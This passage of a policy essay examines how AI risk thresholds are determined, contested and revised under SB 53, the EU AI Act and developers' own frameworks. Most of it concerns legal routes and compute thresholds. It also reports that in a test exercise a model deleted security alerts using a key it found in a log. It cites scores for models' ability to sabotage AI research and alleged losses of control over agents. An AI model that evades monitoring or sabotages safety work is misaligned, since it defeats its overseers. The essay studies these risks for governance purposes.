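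SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue over it, but not over the determination.

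### The developer's rights and the regulator's powers in the EU

The EU AI Act lets developers formally contest a determination. A company can argue that its model is an exception to the compute presumption, but the European Commission may reject the argument as not well enough substantiated. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the company can request a reassessment after six months with new, detailed and objective reasons. It can also challenge the designation in the EU's courts. As in Tsuda's proposal, the party that created the risk bears the burden of proof.

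People other than the developer have far fewer ways to challenge a determination. A scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the test for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, order safeguards, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

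Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint about its developer. A member of the public can write to the panel or the AI Office, but cannot make either act. Suing the Commission is also difficult, because EU courts normally hear such cases only from people directly and individually affected by a decision. *Kraaijeveld* does not help much, since it concerned the discretion that a directive leaves to member states, whereas the EU itself sets the compute threshold.

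### Outside review by agreement

A developer can also invite outsiders to examine its determination, as Anthropic did with METR. Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually grant such access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They recommend standard terms, so that a company can't seek out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They would let companies correct factual errors in a report but not change its conclusions. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, which would help outsiders gather evidence without an invitation.

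Such reviewers can see far more than a litigant would. But a critic cannot demand a review, and the developer does not have to change anything if the reviewer disagrees.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework bars the release of a High model without safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of the required safeguards and so violated SB 53.

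The disputed rule concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to trigger this duty. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it meant the duty to apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had stated this interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

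OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the rule's wording ambiguous. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed with Calvin. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so this is one party's account of its supporters.

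One question for a court would be what the framework means, which judges normally decide for themselves. US courts defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the interpretation doesn't take people by surprise. Under that test, OpenAI would probably struggle to show that its narrower interpretation was not a surprise, because it announced it only with the release. SB 53 would have let OpenAI amend the framework instead, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

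A court might defer to OpenAI's experts on whether the model had long-range autonomy, since that is a technical question. The public evidence is mixed. OpenAI reports in the system card that the model kept up coherent multi-step attacks, "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model triggered security alerts, found a key in a log, used the key to delete the alerts and then completed the task. But it solved nothing on an outside benchmark that tests the planning of multi-stage attacks.

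OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It applied the High rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It had no definitive test for autonomy either, but it concluded that the duty to add safeguards did not apply. If it had treated autonomy the same way as the High rating, it would have added the safeguards.

The safeguards OpenAI describes in detail mostly target malicious users. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, suspending accounts and verifying some users' identities. These would do little to stop a model that was trying to deceive its developer. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found low rates of covert deception, which supports OpenAI's view that the risk was small. But it also scored the model 0.88 out of 1 on its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and warned that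 such gains weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do.

The allegation appears to have led to no penalty or public finding. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. That would change only if Congress created one of the federal regulators now under discussion.

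### Later allegations and lawsuits

The Midas Project made further allegations against OpenAI in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Frontier Governance Framework OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53 promises to give each new model a risk tier in four categories. OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to its evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, one of the four categories.

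This allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for the tiers. The possible penalty is still small. If a court counted every missing tier as a violation, three releases with four categories each would make 12 violations and a maximum penalty of $12 million, about 0.0016 percent of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites for OpenAI.

A challenger also needs to know which document is binding. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. Anthropic's more detailed promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Gallagher regards as legally unenforceable.

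California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The suit is about the Hugging Face attack and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. SB 53 provides only for money penalties, which may explain why the state relied on other laws. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

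Even the state has had trouble getting information from OpenAI. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the California Attorney General's Office served an investigative subpoena on 29 September. The office's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, but a private group without subpoena power would presumably have got less.

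Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of frontier AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. The case will therefore test whether a nonprofit that spends money responding to AI risks has lost enough to sue.

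### What each route lacks

The table applies the AI routes to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, from the point of view of an outsider such as the Midas Project.

| Route | What it could offer | What the outsider lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement of SB 53 | Notice through the system card, and a penalty if the attorney general sues | The internal record, the right to sue, a standard for unclear wording, and an order to add safeguards |
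| SB 53 whistleblower protection | A safety employee could safely report a breach to the attorney general | All five, unless the attorney general acts on the report |
| EU provider's rebuttal | Nothing, because only OpenAI could use it | The record, the right to bring a case and a remedy |
| EU scientific panel's alert | The AI Office could demand documents and test the model | The right to start the process, and access to what the AI Office finds |
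| Review by agreement | A reviewer could read the internal safeguards report | The right to demand a review, a binding standard and a remedy |

Environmental law lets outsiders sue without displacing the state. Under the US Clean Water Act, a citizen who sees a factory breaking its permit can sue 60 days after notifying the government and the factory, if the government has not already sued. Any penalty goes to the Treasury, so the citizen does not profit from it, though a court can award legal costs. With a similar right, the Midas Project could have sued by mid-April 2026.

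A drafter worried about too many lawsuits could limit this right to claims that a developer failed to publish what its framework requires or to apply the safeguards it lists, and leave technical judgements to the regulator. The drafter could also specify that where the framework's wording is unclear, the safeguard applies until the developer publishes an amendment. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to amend its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards, and critics could have objected to the change before the release.

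## Checking and revising the threshold

Complaints and lawsuits can correct a single determination, but they do little to fix a badly placed threshold. An assessor can apply such a threshold correctly and still send harmless cases to a full study while letting dangerous ones pass without one. Assessors discover the harmless cases when they study them, but the dangerous cases below the threshold go unnoticed until someone looks for them or they cause harm.

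### Auditing a sample below the threshold

One way to look is to pick cases from below the threshold at random and assess them as if they were above it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator knows of 500 AI models, 40 of them above its compute threshold. It tests all 40 and finds that 8 are dangerous, so the other 32 are false alarms. It then tests 60 of the 460 models below the threshold and finds 1 dangerous model. If the sample is typical, the number of misses is about

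460 × (1 ÷ 60) ≈ 8,

and the threshold catches only about half of the dangerous models.

One case in 60 gives only a rough estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 miss to about 41. Even a sample with no dangerous models would still be consistent with as many as about 23. The regulator can learn more for the same money by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among models just below the threshold or those with surprisingly good benchmark results, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. It could start with open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's permission.

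*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, advises regulators to raise a compute threshold if evaluations keep finding that the models above it pose little risk. This is a good way to learn from false alarms. But a regulator that tests only the models above its threshold will find plenty of evidence for raising it and hardly any for lowering it.

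### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A determination is also a prediction, so someone can check later whether it came true. Researchers have tried this with environmental studies, and the most common problem was that they could not tell whether the predictions had come true.

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. The auditors could check only 488 of the predictions, because the rest were too vague, lacked data or depended on timing. They judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79 percent of those they could check but 44 percent of the total. Only six unpredicted impacts occurred.

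Researchers who checked 239 forecasts from 29 US impact statements in the 1980s found few that were plainly wrong. But only 30 percent were clearly close to what happened, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ), suggests one reason: practitioners tend to leave uncertainty out of their reports, partly to appear confident and avoid challenge.

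An overall accuracy rate can also hide the one error that matters. Ensia, an environmental magazine, reports that assessments of large dams in the Brazilian Amazon underestimated the flooded area by 65 percent on average. An assessor who made 50 correct predictions about dust and noise but got the size of the reservoir wrong would score 98 percent. An audit should therefore give more weight to the predictions that the finding of significance depended on.

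The British and American audits covered projects that already had a full study, so they tested how good those studies were but provide almost no evidence about projects that never got one.

If AI developers recorded a probability with each determination, auditors could check the probabilities too. Suppose developers give each of 50 models a 2 percent chance of being over a threshold, and later evidence shows that 5 were. If the probabilities were right and the errors independent, 5 or more models would be over the threshold only about 3 times in 1,000. No single company makes 50 such determinations quickly, so someone would have to pool them across the industry. The later evidence could come from better tests, from incidents, or from what users manage to do with the model.

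### How compute thresholds age

A compute threshold needs checking more often than most because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes C operations today takes C ÷ g^t after t years. With g = 3, what takes 10^26 operations now will take

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

in two years. A model with that ability would then be well below California's threshold and barely above the EU's.

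| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years for what takes 10^26 today | Time for a tenfold fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

All four rates have some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The highest central estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict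 limits on AI development.

The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years, so researchers often fit a trend to a handful of models. The Epoch AI essay acknowledges that its author's earlier paper could have given a growth rate up to nine times too high, because the paper assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time.

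The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far, so it includes the gains latecomers make by copying. Distillation alone can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. This catch-up rate is more relevant to a threshold meant to catch a dangerous ability, because it determines how soon a follower can train a model with the same ability using less compute than the threshold. Many of the lower estimates probably understate the problem for such a threshold.

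Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing four- to five-fold a year, so more ordinary models pass a fixed threshold. The same threshold can therefore produce more false alarms and more misses every year. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues want a compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they would raise it as training runs grow. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants a threshold above which governments prohibit training, and says they must lower it once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. Starting from 10^26, two years of the first approach would raise the threshold to between 1.6 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27, while the second would lower it to 1.1 × 10^25 if efficiency improves threefold a year, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

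Lowering the compute threshold also catches old models that nobody considers dangerous any more. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, and use other rules for abilities that now take little compute to achieve. A capability trigger that applies below the compute threshold would cover those abilities, but only if someone tests models below the threshold.

### How many models are over the lines

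Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models, which runs to about mid-2025, identified 33 above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. Epoch AI estimated that only two exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it labels the second figure speculative. Where developers disclosed too little, it often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models over California's threshold.

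Those counts are already old. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by early 2027 and more than 200 by early 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide to be much help to an office deciding how many evaluators to hire.

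A count does not show whether the right models are on the list. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. The Carnegie Endowment points to DeepSeek's models, which fall below California's threshold although US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American ones. This suggests that the threshold misses models it should cover, but does not establish it, because weak safeguards do not prove that a model has a dangerous ability.

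### Who can change the number

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission largely decides when a change is necessary, so the duty is weaker than "shall" suggests.

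The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans the following month. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April, the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. At the end of July the threshold was still 10^25.

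California's procedure is slower by design. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the definitions in SB 53 need updating, but only the Legislature can change them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update them by regulation. A bill that follows the first report would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after SB 53 became law. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the governor signed the law will take about 8.4 × 10^24 by then.

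Leaving the number to elected legislators makes it harder for a regulator to expand its own authority. But the EU's method is better for a quantity that may lose nine-tenths of its meaning in one or two years, provided someone sets a date for using it. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by a dedicated body to fixed reviews, because a breakthrough could come before the next review. They reject an automatic formula, such as a tenth of the largest known training run, partly because leading developers could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. They also want regulators to publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, because a training run takes two to six months and a developer needs to know which rules will apply when it ends.

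### NEPA's rules, 1978 to 2026

A threshold can go decades without revision and then change with each administration, as the US definition of "significantly" did. The Council on Environmental Quality issued its binding rules in 1978, corrected typographical errors in 1979, and amended one provision in 1986. It did not change the text again until 2020.

In July 2020, under President Trump, the council replaced context and intensity with a shorter instruction to consider the affected environment and the degree of the effects. It also repealed the definition of cumulative impact. It argued that agencies were writing too much about speculative and remote effects, and that controversy over an effect was too subjective a test.

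President Biden's council reversed this in two steps. In April 2022 it restored indirect and cumulative effects, arguing that agencies had decades of experience with these terms and might otherwise overlook real harm, including harm to the climate. In May 2024 it restored context and intensity, with a revised list of factors. Agencies had barely begun to apply the new version when the administration changed again.

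The third reversal turned on the council's legal authority rather than the merits of any definition. The 1978 rules relied on President Carter's 1977 executive order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The council concluded that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies, and in February it published a rule removing all its regulations. A federal judge had just reached a similar view of the council's powers in a case brought by Iowa and other states, though an appeals court later vacated that decision. The removal became final, without changes, on 8 January 2026.

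Supporters of the removal told the council that agencies know their own programmes best, and that opponents of development had used the old rules to stifle projects. Critics replied that the rules had protected the environment through a coordinated federal approach since 1978, and that removing them would cause uncertainty. Both sides may be right, because procedures tailored to each agency are also harder for outsiders to learn.

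Agencies now apply the statute and their own procedures, such as the FAA's Order 1050.1G. In its February 2025 guidance, the council told agencies to start from the 2020 rule when writing those procedures, and noted that the statute refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and never to cumulative ones. An agency may still have to consider accumulated harm, but a challenger can no longer quote a government-wide definition of it.

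The main warning for AI is that a threshold can disappear if it depends on an order that one president can revoke, as happened to a definition that had lasted four decades. A legislature that wants a threshold to last should put the test itself in the statute, as the EU did with "high-impact capabilities", and delegate only the number.

### When developers revise their own thresholds

A company can revise its policy much faster than a government can. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions that took effect between February and May 2026, and a fifth followed in July. Some revisions clearly correct mistakes. In October 2024, the company reported that in its first year under the policy it had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic prompting techniques out of some tests, and failed to design others around a promised safety margin. Publishing these failures is good evidence that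 the company was learning, but two of the remedies loosened the rules. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and accepted that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence.

Other revisions came at more awkward times. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company called the change minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

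On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but wrote that ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Despite how the timing looks, Anthropic was probably not just trying to escape the duty to report on sabotage risk, because it had already responded to the doubt by promising such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

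OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, while it was still assessing Astra, but it applied the old hacking threshold and found that the model had met it. The rewrite looks much more like an effort to learn from experience than an attempt to avoid its obligations. xAI is at the other extreme, because it removed numerical thresholds just after its model had exceeded them.

Timing alone cannot distinguish the two. People rarely read a threshold closely until a model approaches it, so that is also when they find its flaws. The table lists signs an outsider can check.

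| | Suggests learning | Suggests moving the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | A test failure, incident or audit that others can examine | None, or only the cost of complying |
| Timing | Before anyone has seen the new model's results | After a result near or over the line |
| Direction | Some changes tighten the rules | Nearly every change loosens them |
| The new model | The company also applies the old wording | The company applies only the new wording |

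### Safeguards on revision

One safeguard is a public adoption process like the one California requires for general CEQA thresholds. But an agency can still choose a threshold for a single project without that process. The same exception would matter more in AI, because a developer with three or four major releases a year could treat each one as a special case.

Public comment also has limits. The council received 108,385 submissions on its removal of the NEPA rules, about 457 of them unique, and changed nothing. Its rule took effect 15 days after comments closed, which led some people to call the comment process meaningless. The council made no changes partly because it said it lacked the legal authority to keep the old rules, an objection that arguments about their usefulness could not address.

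Requiring developers to state their reasons is less burdensome, but SB 53 gives them 30 days after a change to publish those reasons. A developer could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. Requiring 60 days' advance notice would prevent this, as would a rule that the old wording governs any model whose tests have begun. Neither rule should delay a change that makes the policy stricter, because a developer that discovers a new danger needs to act on it at once.

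The most informative safeguard is to report the result under both the old and the new wording for the first year after a change, because the wording can determine whether the threshold is met. Anthropic's February 2026 policy could have set the threshold at AI doubling either the pace of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. The company chose the first reading in an April clarification. The estimates that METR and its researcher Thomas Kwa produced later that year fall on opposite sides of the twofold threshold.

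| Reading of "doubling" | Estimate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace of progress in AI capabilities | 1.9 (METR) | Just below |
| Output of each researcher | More than 2 (Kwa) | Above |

The clarification was probably honest, since the pace of progress is closer to the danger Anthropic had described, and the company declared the threshold met in November even on the stricter reading. But readers of the April notice learned only that neither of that month's edits would "significantly change the substance of the policy". If the notice had included both results, they could have judged that for themselves.
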